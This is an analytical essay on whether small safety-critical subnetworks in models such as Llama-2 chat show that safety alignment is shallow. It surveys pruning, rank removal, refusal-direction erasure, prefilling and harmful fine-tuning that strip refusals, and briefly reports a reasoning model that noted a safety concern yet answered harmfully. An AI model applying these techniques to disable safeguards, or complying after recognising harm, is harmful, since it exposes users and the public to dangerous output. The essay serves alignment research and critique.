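# What small safety-critical subnetworks imply about the depth of alignment

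## Aligned language models and their safety-critical parts

Safety alignment trains a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, and a small share of them can be indispensable to its safety. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched Llama-2 chat, a family of open models from Meta, for weights that mattered to refusals but not to ordinary tasks. After they set fewer than 3% of the weights to zero, the model complied with nearly every harmful request in their test, while its average score on ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model.

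A safety-critical subnetwork is a set of weights, neurons or directions whose removal sharply reduces safe behaviour but leaves general ability mostly intact. If refusals depend on a small subnetwork, alignment may be shallow, in the sense that safety training left the rest of the model largely unchanged. But this inference depends on what "small" and "shallow" mean, and researchers use both words for several different things.

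### How a chat model comes about

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) describes how the original GPT-3 often responded to a plain factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it. Base models also show no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

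Post-training covers everything after that. Instruction tuning continues the training on example prompts paired with good responses. In preference tuning, raters judge which of several responses is better, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the chat model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Both include safety alignment, through examples and ratings that favour declining harmful requests. Safety alignment is narrower than having good values, since a model could refuse every request on a list of harmful topics and still flatter or mislead its users. Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model, and it can continue after release because anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it again.

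A weight is one learned number in the network, stored with others in a large table, or matrix. A neuron is a unit that uses many weights at once, thousands of them in the 7-billion-weight Llama-2. Wei and colleagues call single weights "neurons", so their 3% figure is easy to misread as a share of these larger units. The matrices form layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's information separately.

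Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular text, so unlike the weights, they change with the prompt. In Llama-2 7B, each token has a running list of 4,096 activations, and each layer adds its own contribution to that list. The list can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers can average the points for prompts the model refuses, average the points for prompts it answers, and check whether the two averages differ. The direction from one average to the other is a refusal direction.

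### Scoring refusal and utility

The usual measure of lost safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues computed it on 100 requests and counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked stock refusal phrases. Phrase matching takes little compute, but it also counts an attack as successful when the model is too damaged to write sentences. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, therefore gave each reply two scores, one for refusal phrases and one from a separate classifier that detects unsafe content. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, had GPT-4 grade replies from 1 to 5 and counted an attack as successful only if the reply scored 5.

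In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ablated (zeroed) both the weights behind harmful answers and the weights behind refusal in the same model. The model then often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, which phrase matching would have counted as a successful attack. The paper's own scoring method, which runs from 0 to 1, assigns low scores to replies without usable content. An attack success rate from one study and a harmfulness score from another therefore measure different things, even when both look like percentages.

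Utility means performance on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. Wei and colleagues measure it as average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of reading, common sense and school science. Three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so blind guessing would score about 0.375. A fall from 0.58 to just above 0.5 is therefore less trivial than it looks, because the model could have lost up to two-fifths of its margin over guessing. The tests also don't require the model to write anything. Orgad and colleagues ran a wider battery that included mathematics, code and open-ended instructions, and the largest loss after their own ablation was in following instructions. The pruned models in this literature are better described as mostly intact than as intact.

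### Three different sizes

A small change to a network can remove a behaviour that many components carry, just as cutting one cable can darken a whole building. The number of components that carry a behaviour, the size of the smallest change that removes it, and the size of the smallest change that installs it can differ by orders of magnitude.

Many components seem to be involved in refusal. Wei and colleagues point out that to decline a request for steps to commit fraud, a model has to parse the request, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable reply. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads (small units within the attention parts) of the 7-billion-weight model. For more than half of the heads, the classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 95% accuracy. This is limited evidence that those heads contribute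 to refusal, because the prompts also differ in topic and wording, and the model may not use the information present in a head. Still, information that could help the model recognise harm is spread widely.

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2026) remove whole neurons and channels instead of single weights, and reach a compatible conclusion by sorting the same model's units into groups. Only 1.3% of the units served safety alone, while about 70% contributed to both safety and utility. They write that safety relies on the small group but is "not constructed by" it. Orgad and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the model collapses if they keep only the weights they isolate and set the rest to zero. Their ablations show that certain weights are necessary for a behaviour, but not what else the behaviour requires.

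The striking numbers in this field come mostly from experiments that remove weights. Three per cent of 7 billion weights is about 210 million, which is a small share but still a large number. Orgad and colleagues remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or at most about 80,000 in Llama-3.1 8B. Those weights support the production of harmful answers, and removing them makes the model safer, so their number does not measure the size of the refusal mechanism.

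The number of weights pruned to remove refusal itself depends heavily on the method. Orgad and colleagues used two procedures, their own and an older one from Wei and colleagues, and got similar behaviour from both, although the older procedure removed about 2,600 times as many weights. They report almost no overlap between the two sets, 0.02% in Llama-3.1 8B. That figure needs care because, if it is a share of the two sets combined, it could not exceed about 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. Whatever the overlap, the difference in size shows that a pruning count establishes only that removing that many weights is enough, not that removing fewer would fail.

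A safety-critical part can also be small in the number of dimensions it occupies. In each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction whose erasure from the activations sharply reduces refusals. In Llama-2 7B, that is one dimension out of 4,096. However, the method erases the direction at every layer and every token, so a behaviour that depends on few dimensions need not be confined to one part of the network. A single direction may also be too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 sets of refusals and finds them geometrically distinct, with safety refusals grouping apart from refusals over missing abilities or unclear instructions. The different kinds of refusal seem to share a common core, with additional features specific to each.

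Installing the behaviour can also take few parameters. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on a 14-billion-weight reasoning model in which a rank-1 matrix update, the smallest possible kind, was enough for the best results on safety and reasoning together. A rank-1 update changes a matrix by the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, about 8,000 free numbers therefore determine the change to nearly 17 million weights. Such an update takes little information to specify but can change a great many weights, so it would register as very large in a pruning study that counted changed weights.

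### Four meanings of "shallow"

Subnetwork size is directly relevant to only one sense of "shallow", which is that a behaviour is confined to few components. Qi and colleagues instead call safety alignment shallow when training has changed mainly the first few tokens of an answer, so that a model that does not begin with a refusal such as "I cannot" continues much as its base model would.

A behaviour can also be shallow because it is easily reversed. In one experiment, six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama-2 chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

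Alignment can also be shallow because it has no connection to what the model understands or to its other values, which is Millière's main complaint. He argues that preference tuning reinforces particular pairings of input and output without giving the model a general way to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness when the two conflict. A made-up emergency can then lead the model to give an answer it would normally refuse to give. He contrasts this with people, who can override a first reaction by deliberating about which norm matters more in the case at hand. He also does not think that better general reasoning has fixed the problem. When he tested DeepSeek R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, the model sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and still gave the harmful answer.

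In practice, a model's safety can deepen in one sense without deepening as much in another. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 chat further on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded in 42.1% of cases before this training and 2.8% afterwards. Safety now extended much deeper into the answer, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, even if the attack success rate was often lower than before. An engineer worried about tampering would therefore rate this model quite differently from one worried about clever prompts. Qi and colleagues remark that safety depth "may be multi-dimensional".

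*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), by contrast, provides evidence that a model's recognition of harm can extend further into an answer than its safe behavior does. The experiment interrupts an answer partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examines the activations at that point. The further into a harmful answer the marker comes, the more cleanly those activations separate harmful from harmless text. The model can thus be well into an answer it should have refused while its internal signs of harm grow stronger. A classifier on activations cannot determine whether this recognition amounts to understanding, let alone to valuing anything.

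### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Researchers suspected that alignment was shallow before the pruning studies. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If the hypothesis held, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment, so they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference tuning. Human judges found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

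"Alignment" here meant being a useful assistant, and safety was secondary. The training set held 13 prompts with some toxicity or malice, each paired with a partial or full refusal. The resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. The 13 examples had some effect but did not make the model dependably safe.

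Li and Kim later narrowed the hypothesis to safety because it is hard to tell whether a model that fails at a mathematics problem lacks the knowledge or the right format for using it. A model that can carry out a malicious request plainly has the knowledge, so safety training must be adding something else. On their account, it adds a choice between fulfilling and refusing the request, along with a few standard ways of refusing, and a choice between two options should need few components.

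To test their hypothesis, the researchers compared the activations for a harmful request alone with those for the same request followed by the start of a refusal or the start of a compliant answer. The activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal in aligned models and to those for the compliant answer in unaligned models. The researchers acknowledge that this pattern is necessary for their hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since safety training may also make subtler changes that the hypothesis leaves out.

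The weak point has always been the step from "a small change can do it" to "a small change is what training made". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) presses this against the earlier studies: they show that superficial methods can produce alignment to a certain degree, and leave open how much of actual alignment is superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, add that the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics could therefore read it as predicting that performance levels off after very little post-training, and then point to the many tasks where it does not. (Their own remedy is to measure the shortest program that adapts a model to a task.)

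Supporters had measured smallness by how few training examples or changed parameters were needed to install a behaviour, or by whether a well-designed prompt could install it without changing the weights. These measures don't show how many weights carry the behaviour or how many must be deleted to remove it, which is what pruning and activation studies aim to measure.

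## The two readings of a small critical part and what each predicts

A pruning study can show that a model stops refusing once a tiny set of its weights is removed, but the number of weights is compatible with two readings of why so few matter. The thin-layer reading is that safety training added a small, detachable mechanism and left the rest of the model unchanged. The compact-encoding reading is that the critical part is small because it draws on concepts and dispositions that much of the model holds.

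### The thin-layer reading

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) state this reading most clearly in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They argue that fine-tuning rarely alters the abilities a model acquired in pretraining, and that it typically adds a minimal transformation on top of them, a "wrapper", which makes the abilities appear to have changed. A chat model with a safety wrapper would still have every harmful ability of its base model, and a developer could accidentally remove the wrapper by fine-tuning the model for an unrelated task.

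Their main evidence comes from small networks with artificial tasks, where they could control which abilities pretraining supplied. One network learned to count certain letters in a string, practicing almost entirely on the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The network could score perfectly by counting a as before and adding one, and it seems to have done roughly that. When the fine-tuning used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the network better at counting a again and worse at the new task. Small language models that write children's stories behaved similarly. After fine-tuning discouraged plot twists, the models relearned them with much less training than a control model whose pretraining data contained none.

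These networks are very different from a commercial chat model, but the paper also draws a distinction that bears on refusal more directly than its neuron counts do. An ability is strongly relevant to a new task if some transformation of it gives correct answers across the whole range of cases, and weakly relevant if the answers are correct only on the training examples. For example, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to continuing a film review in the same spirit, but spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, since "definitely not bad" can open a favourable review. The researchers found localised wrappers where the available ability was weakly relevant. Where it was strongly relevant, fine-tuning mostly amplified its use. The best evidence for wrappers therefore comes from networks that had a shortcut available, and how far it applies to refusal depends on whether safety training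 also takes a shortcut. Qi and colleagues describe one possible shortcut, in which training makes a few refusal openings more likely and changes little else.

Millière's criticism that models have no general way to settle conflicts between norms is close to this reading. He argues that developers can patch a model against each new attack without fixing the underlying weakness. His argument is about how a model settles conflicts, so it would still hold if refusal turned out to involve most of the network.

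### The compact-encoding reading

The case for compact encoding is that safety training may have little to add to what a model learned in pretraining. To refuse sensibly, a model must recognise harmful requests, which often takes knowledge of their field, as Millière notes in arguing against proposals to erase hazardous knowledge from models. Pretraining supplies such knowledge, along with many examples of people judging, forbidding and declining things.

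A three-line program can be short because it does something trivial or because it calls a library of a million lines, and its length alone doesn't show which. On the compact-encoding reading, what safety training adds is like the short program, and what the model learned in pretraining is like the library. The strongest version of this reading holds that the critical part itself belongs to the model's general machinery. Damaging the weights that matter for refusal would then also affect how the model gives advice or judges someone's conduct.

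Researchers have mostly argued for parts of this reading. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety occupies its own region of weight space. They compared the weights of a base model and its aligned version to find the directions in which alignment had moved the weights most. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model separately on mathematics problems and harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful update than for the mathematical one. Instead, both updates had stronger effects than when they were restricted to random directions. The researchers also compared updates from harmful, useful and safety training in pairs, and the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair. They conclude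 that safety is deeply entangled with general learning.

That supports at most half of the compact-encoding reading. A direction may affect everything because the network is sensitive there, without any link to a concept of harm. The tests also covered only linear subspaces, so a nonlinear separation is still possible.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) endorse neither reading. They accept localised refusal components as evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular, but deny that this shows "safety as a whole is merely an appended filter".

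### A new switch on an old judgement

On an intermediate view, post-training adds a small switch and connects it to an ability to recognize harm that the model had already learned in pretraining. Li and Kim come close to this view, since they treat safety alignment as teaching the model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request. In the terms of Jain and colleagues, training would have found a small transformation of a strongly relevant ability.

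Such alignment would be shallow in two senses. The switch would consist of few components, and anyone with access to the weights could easily reverse it. The judgement behind the switch, however, could involve much of the network. Safety would extend beyond the first words of an answer only if the switch kept operating as the answer went on, and the switch's size doesn't determine whether it does. The model might also remain shallow in Millière's sense, since detecting harm well and refusing in response isn't deliberation. The intermediate view therefore shares a good deal with the thin-layer view, but the two differ on whether the model recognises anything when it refuses.

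### Two machines with the same critical part

A toy example shows why a small critical part need not mean a shallow judgement. Suppose 1,000 units each test a request in a different way and vote on whether it is harmful. The votes go to a single gate, which triggers a refusal if more than 500 units vote "harmful". A typical harmful request gets 800 such votes.

An experimenter removes one part at a time. Removing any one voter still leaves the request with at least 799 votes, so the machine refuses it. The experimenter would have to remove 300 of the units that voted "harmful" before this request got through. Removing the gate ends every refusal and does not change the answers to ordinary requests. The critical set is one part out of 1,001, or about 0.1% of the machine, even though a thousand units share the judgement.

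A hypothetical keyword machine of the same size has a gate that takes its input directly from the text and triggers a refusal whenever the request contains a word from a fixed list. The other 1,000 units do unrelated work, and none assesses harm. Removing the gate again ends every refusal and leaves everything else intact, so the critical set again has one member.

Ablation can't distinguish the two machines because it finds the narrowest point on the route from request to refusal. Graph theorists call this a minimum cut, the fewest parts whose removal breaks every path from input to output. The size of a minimum cut doesn't show how much computation happens before it.

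Other experiments do distinguish them. If someone rewords a harmful request to avoid every listed word, the voting machine can still refuse but the keyword machine will comply. A harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer process might trigger the keyword machine. After the gate is removed, a researcher could still read the tally of votes inside the voting machine. If other parts of the machine use that tally, the machine might label a request as harmful when asked to classify it, and then answer the request anyway.

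Real networks are messier than either machine. They may have several gates and parallel routes, and their judgements of harm may be mediocre. But to conclude that alignment is shallow because the critical part is small, we would have to rule out the voting machine, and a count of critical weights can't do that. The count can't rule out the keyword machine either, so a small critical part isn't evidence of hidden depth.

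### What a lesion can locate

Neurologists faced this problem long before researchers began pruning neural networks. In *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain* (1874), the English neurologist Hughlings Jackson discussed patients who had lost all speech after damage to the left half of the brain. He believed the damage most often affected one small part of the frontal lobe, but he declined to place speech there, writing that locating the damage that destroys speech is different from locating speech.

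He reasoned partly from what these patients could still do. A speechless man understood the words "gold is yellow" when he heard them, so some of his processes for words must have survived. Such a patient might even swear when vexed. The voting machine without its gate is similar, because it has lost an output but kept much of the machinery behind it. A closer parallel would be a language model that complied with harmful requests but still correctly classified them as harmful. Such a model would be evidence against the idea that refusal had been a mere keyword filter, but a switch added to a judgement the model could already make would explain its behaviour.

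The psychologist Richard Gregory raised a different difficulty in an interview for Web of Stories. A radio may howl when someone removes a part, but this doesn't mean the part was a howl suppressor. The radio is now a modified system, and every other part works under new conditions. Gregory's point applies to the claim that ablation exposes the unaligned model underneath. A pruned chat model that answers harmful requests is a new system, and only a direct comparison with the base model can show how similar the two are.

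Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed. These transistors perform simple operations such as addition, which are not specific to any game, but a naive experimenter might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

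The same objection applies to the label "safety-critical" because it depends on which other behaviours the experimenters test. Weights that seem specific to refusal when experimenters compare it with answering multiple-choice questions might also support honesty or tact. Jonas and Kording add that their lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation at every step. Language model researchers can get closer to that ideal by writing pairs of prompts that differ in harmfulness and as little else as possible.

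### Necessity, sufficiency and dissociation

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if activating the component produces the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes a test of sufficiency, in which researchers stimulated cells in a monkey's auditory cortex during a sorting task and biased its choices towards the category they normally respond to. A component can be sufficient without being necessary. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, researchers had argued in several studies that the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, isn't necessary for retrieving a memory, and this could have led people to overlook that its activity can be sufficient for retrieval.

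Even a component that passes both tests may not contain the judgement. The gate in the voting machine is necessary for refusal, and it is also sufficient, since forcing it on would make the machine refuse to give a pancake recipe. But the gate's only information about harm is the tally it receives.

A lost behaviour also doesn't reliably show where the damage is. After Broca linked difficulty producing speech to one area of the brain, some researchers assumed that every patient with this difficulty had damage there. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* points out that if a function depends on a distributed system, the symptom shows only that some part of the system is damaged. Similarly, two pruning methods can abolish refusal by removing different weights, without either method being mistaken.

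Most pruning studies aim for a single dissociation, an ablation that impairs refusal and spares ordinary tasks. But refusal might just be more fragile, so that almost any damage would affect it first. A double dissociation also requires another ablation that impairs ordinary tasks and spares refusal. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* recounts the textbook case, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

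*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a short proof that a double dissociation between two scores cannot be explained by a single quantity if neither score ever falls when that quantity rises. For a language model, suppose that refusal and utility both depend on such a quantity p, perhaps the general health of the network. Ablation A impairs refusal and ablation B impairs utility. Refusal is lower after A than after B, so p must be lower after A. But utility is higher after A, so p must also be higher after A, which is a contradiction.

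A double dissociation doesn't show that the network has two separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* refers to a substantial literature in which distributed networks produce double dissociations without separable components. In *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, a memory model with no dedicated verbal or spatial module reproduces a double dissociation after principled changes to a few parameters, on the assumption that the tasks differ mainly in the features they encode. The voting machine could also produce one if it had a unit for arithmetic. Removing that unit would ruin its sums without affecting its refusals, and removing the gate would do the opposite. This would separate refusal from arithmetic but wouldn't show how the machine recognises harm.

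### Where the readings disagree

Researchers can't decide between the readings just by checking whether refusal disappears. The table lists the predictions of the strong form of each reading and of the intermediate view.

| Question | Thin-layer reading | Compact-encoding reading | Intermediate view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ablation spare other aligned behaviour, such as honesty? | Yes | No, related behaviour weakens too | Yes, if only the switch is gone |
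| Do the critical parts predate alignment training? | No, training creates them | Yes, with a related role in the base model | The recognition of harm does, the switch does not |
| Do different methods find one stable region? | Yes | No, the sets vary | Yes for the switch, no for the recognition |
| Is safety more compact than other trained abilities? | Yes, if safety is a special case | No | Not more than other simple choices |
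| Does a small change stay local? | Yes | No, it shifts related behaviour | Yes, unless it alters the recognition |
| Does spreading safety over more components make it sturdier? | Yes | Mainly against the removal of components | Yes for the switch, little for errors of recognition |

The best test for a keyword filter is whether the critical components already responded to harm, or influenced what the base model wrote about it, before the model was trained to refuse. Their presence in the base model is not enough, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and so every component predates it. Evidence that they already played either role would count against the pure thin-layer reading, but not against the intermediate view, which, like compact encoding, expects the base model to recognize harm.

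To separate compact encoding from the intermediate view, researchers have to measure behaviour other than refusal. If a critical part also supported honesty, it would be more than a switch for declining requests. The same goes for a small change, made by training on one narrow topic, that altered a model's conduct on many others. Gregory's radio is a reason for caution, since crude damage can also disturb many behaviours at once. The evidence would be much stronger if the affected behaviours were related in meaning and the model's unrelated abilities stayed intact.

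Agreement between methods does little to distinguish the two readings. The voting machine and the keyword machine each have one stable gate, which any competent method should find. Disagreement fits compact encoding better, but a model with several redundant keyword filters could also produce it.

Comparing safety with other trained abilities tests a narrower claim, that the small size of safety-critical parts reveals something specific to safety. If a trained writing style proved as compact as safety, the result would undermine that claim. Jain and colleagues could accept the result and still hold the thin-layer reading, because they think that fine-tuning in general produces wrappers.

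Spreading safety over more components should help against pruning whichever reading is right, since an attacker facing two independent gates has to remove both. But if the gates rely on a bad keyword list, adding more of them would not improve the list. By contrast, *ShallowDefend* (2026) concentrates safety in one explicit, trained decision, on the view that such a decision can serve as a point of control.

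## Evidence from removing weights

Nobody can test every possible deletion in a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers in pruning studies estimate beforehand which deletions would matter. This takes little compute because software can score every weight at once from a modest number of example texts. The researchers then use the scores to choose which weights to delete, and the percentages they report depend heavily on how they choose.

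### Scoring and subtracting

Wei and colleagues began with texts in which Llama-2 chat declines a harmful request. The loss on such a text is a number that rises as the model finds the refusal less probable, given the request. For every weight, standard training software can compute the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w. If the slope stayed constant along the way, the loss would change by −w times the slope. The score is the size of this estimated change, whatever its sign:

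score = |w × slope|

A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.08 therefore scores 0.04. Wei and colleagues calculated each weight's safety score by averaging such scores over 128 harmful requests paired with refusals. They calculated its utility score the same way, using 128 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers.

The method scores each weight as if it were the only one removed. If two weights are redundant, removing either may change nothing, so both can score near zero even though removing the pair would end a behaviour. Because the score measures only the size of the effect, a weight that makes refusals less likely can score as high as one that supports them.

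Ten invented weights are enough to show the next step. Suppose the researchers take the four highest scores on each list.

| Weight | Safety score | Utility score | Top four for safety | Top four for utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 80 | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 70 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 40 | 5 | Yes | No |
| E | 30 | 50 | No | No |
| F | 20 | 10 | No | No |
| G | 10 | 70 | No | Yes |
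| H | 5 | 30 | No | No |
| I | 3 | 2 | No | No |
| J | 2 | 8 | No | No |

The safety list is A, B, C and D. Deleting all four would probably wreck the model, since A, B and C are also on the utility list. The researchers therefore subtract the utility list from the safety list, which leaves only D, and report that 10% of the weights are critical to safety. But D accounts for only 40 of the 350 points in the safety column, less than half of A's score. The 10% figure excludes every weight that refusal shares with ordinary tasks, however much refusal depends on it.

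The size of the remainder also depends on the two cut-offs. If the researchers subtract only the top three utility weights, C stays in the critical set and the figure doubles to 20%. If they also extend the safety list to five, E joins and the figure rises to 30%. Wei and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs, from 0.1% to 90% of the weights, and reported the pairs that gave the best trade-off between lost refusals and preserved accuracy. Their 3% figure therefore comes from a search for deletions that reduce refusals and do little other damage.

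### Llama-2 chat with and without the subtraction

The search succeeded in the 7-billion-weight model, where the 3% deletion ended nearly all refusals while accuracy fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. The 13-billion-weight model behaved similarly. Deleting less than 1% of the weights was enough to compromise the 7-billion-weight model under two kinds of attack, with accuracy still above 0.53. One attack adds an optimised string to the request, and the other samples several answers and counts the worst.

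Wei and colleagues got a similar result by removing ranks. A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 components, which are very simple matrices, and they ordered these by how much each contributes to a layer's output on a given set of texts. They took the components that mattered for refusals, subtracted whatever part pointed in the same direction as the components that mattered for ordinary answers, and removed the rest from the model. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or 2.5%, greatly raised the attack success rate. In one configuration, accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the attack success rate reached more than 90% under both attacks and 71% in normal use, so the model still refused more than a quarter of plainly worded requests.

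The paper's less quoted result comes from deleting the weights with the highest safety scores without doing the subtraction. Refusals disappeared again, but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the most safety-relevant rank lowered it to 0.38. Both scores are about what random guessing would produce. Wei and colleagues suggest that such a model may be unable to write grammatical text, so the loss of refusals doesn't necessarily mean that it complied.

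These findings should be read together, since they come from the same model and the same kind of scoring. A small set of weights matters to refusals and little else, but the weights most important to refusals are also important to nearly everything else the model does. Citing only the 3% figure for the thin-layer reading leaves out the larger part of what the scores picked up. The 0.35 figure is weak support for compact encoding, though, because the top-scored weights may just be the ones the model needs to write any English sentence, including a refusal. That would tie refusal to the model's command of language, which nobody disputes, and not to its concept of harm.

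Wei and colleagues scored the weights once on complete refusals and once on only the part that signals refusal, such as an opening apology, and the two versions worked about equally well. This also suggests that the 3% set may consist largely of weights that help produce the opening of a refusal and have little bearing on how the model decides that a request is harmful.

The safety and utility scores also overlapped less in the feed-forward parts of the network than in the attention parts, so whatever is specific to refusal is easier to separate in the feed-forward parts. Deleting whole attention heads, chosen because a classifier could detect harmfulness from them, worked less well than deleting individual weights. Evidently, a head can carry information about harm without being one that only refusal depends on.

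### Removing whole units

When Wei and colleagues deleted 10% of weights at random, accuracy fell below 0.5 and safety also weakened. Refusals may therefore just be fragile. Ruling that out requires a double dissociation, in which deleting one set of weights harms safety but not accuracy, and deleting another harms accuracy but not safety. Li and Kim come closest to providing one.

They hypothesized that safety training adds an implicit binary classification, fulfil or refuse, that a few units should be able to support. To find those units, they scored each neuron or channel by multiplying how much its activity varied across a set of texts by the squared size of its outgoing weights. They then ranked the units by safety score minus utility score. The highest-ranked units were candidates for safety alone, and the lowest-ranked were candidates for utility alone.

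| Model | Units removed | Utility (%) | Attack success with system prompt (%) | Attack success without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | None | 58.3 | 3 | 18 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | Safety units, 1.3% | 56.9 | 19 | 84 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | Utility units, 13.3% | 42.7 | 23 | 48 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | None | 61.2 | 2 | 29 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | Safety units, 1.4% | 57.6 | 80 | 93 |
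| Llama-3 8B Instruct | Utility units, 6.8% | 44.4 | 16 | 24 |

In Llama-3, removing the safety units raised average attack success from 15.5% to 86.5% and cost 3.6 points of utility. Removing the utility units cost 16.8 points of utility and raised average attack success only to 20%. This is the crossed pattern that a double dissociation requires. For Llama-2, Li and Kim report that removing the safety units raised the average from 10% to 66%. (The two rates they list after the removal average 51.5%, so the separate figures are safer to use.)

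The pattern in Llama-2 holds only without a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. With one, removing the utility units damaged refusals slightly more than removing the safety units did. The dissociation also depends on what a badly damaged model writes. Removing Llama-3's utility units raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from under 8 to 269, so it was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 269 equally likely tokens. A classifier that looks for harmful content would label the resulting nonsense safe, whereas phrase matching would not.

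With its safety units removed, Llama-2 complied with 84% of harmful requests without the system prompt but only 19% with it. The model had evidently kept most of what it needs to refuse, and the deletion had mainly weakened its tendency to refuse without the prompt. This is what one would expect if the deleted units activated a refusal mechanism that the context could also activate. But the prompt helped much less in Llama-3, where compliance was 80% even with it, so this can't be assumed of aligned models in general.

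Li and Kim also define a critical set differently from other researchers. They look for the largest set of units whose removal hurts safety while utility stays roughly steady. A rival method they test looks for the smallest set whose removal noticeably hurts safety. On the same Llama-2 model, the rival method selects 0.4% of the neurons, while theirs selects 1.3%. Some of the spread in published percentages therefore comes from differing definitions.

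Li and Kim also sorted the base model's units, but only into those that served ordinary tasks and those that were redundant. Nearly nine-tenths of the units that were safety-critical in the chat model had served ordinary tasks in the base model. Alignment training mostly repurposed units that were already in use, even though about 15% of the base model's units were redundant. This is evidence against the idea that safety is a module added in spare capacity. It doesn't show that the repurposed units already responded to harm, because they did not score the base model for safety.

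### Does refusal depend on reasoning?

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) propose that models learn to spot superficial markers of harm and give a stock refusal without working out why the request is harmful. To test this, they disabled the parts of a model that seemed most important for reasoning and checked whether it became less safe.

The parts were attention heads, although the paper calls them neurons. For each head, Hu and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on that head's activations alone. They trained one set of probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless questions and another, as a proxy for reasoning, to distinguish correct answers to commonsense questions from wrong ones. The harm probes were almost perfectly accurate at every layer of Llama-2 7B chat. The reasoning probes stayed near 50% accuracy, which is chance,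 for the first 11 layers and rose above 60% only later.

The researchers then disabled the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers that had the best reasoning probes. Afterwards, the reasoning probes performed near chance throughout the network, while the harm probes still had close to 100% accuracy. The researchers conclude that refusals do not rely on reasoning ability.

The probes don't support that conclusion, because a harm probe measures whether a classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a head's activations, not whether the model refuses. As in Wei and colleagues' test of attention heads, the two groups also differed in topic and wording, since the harmless prompts were factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine. Almost any working language model, including a base model that never refuses, would represent such differences. The probes could therefore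 have remained just as accurate even if the model had stopped refusing altogether.

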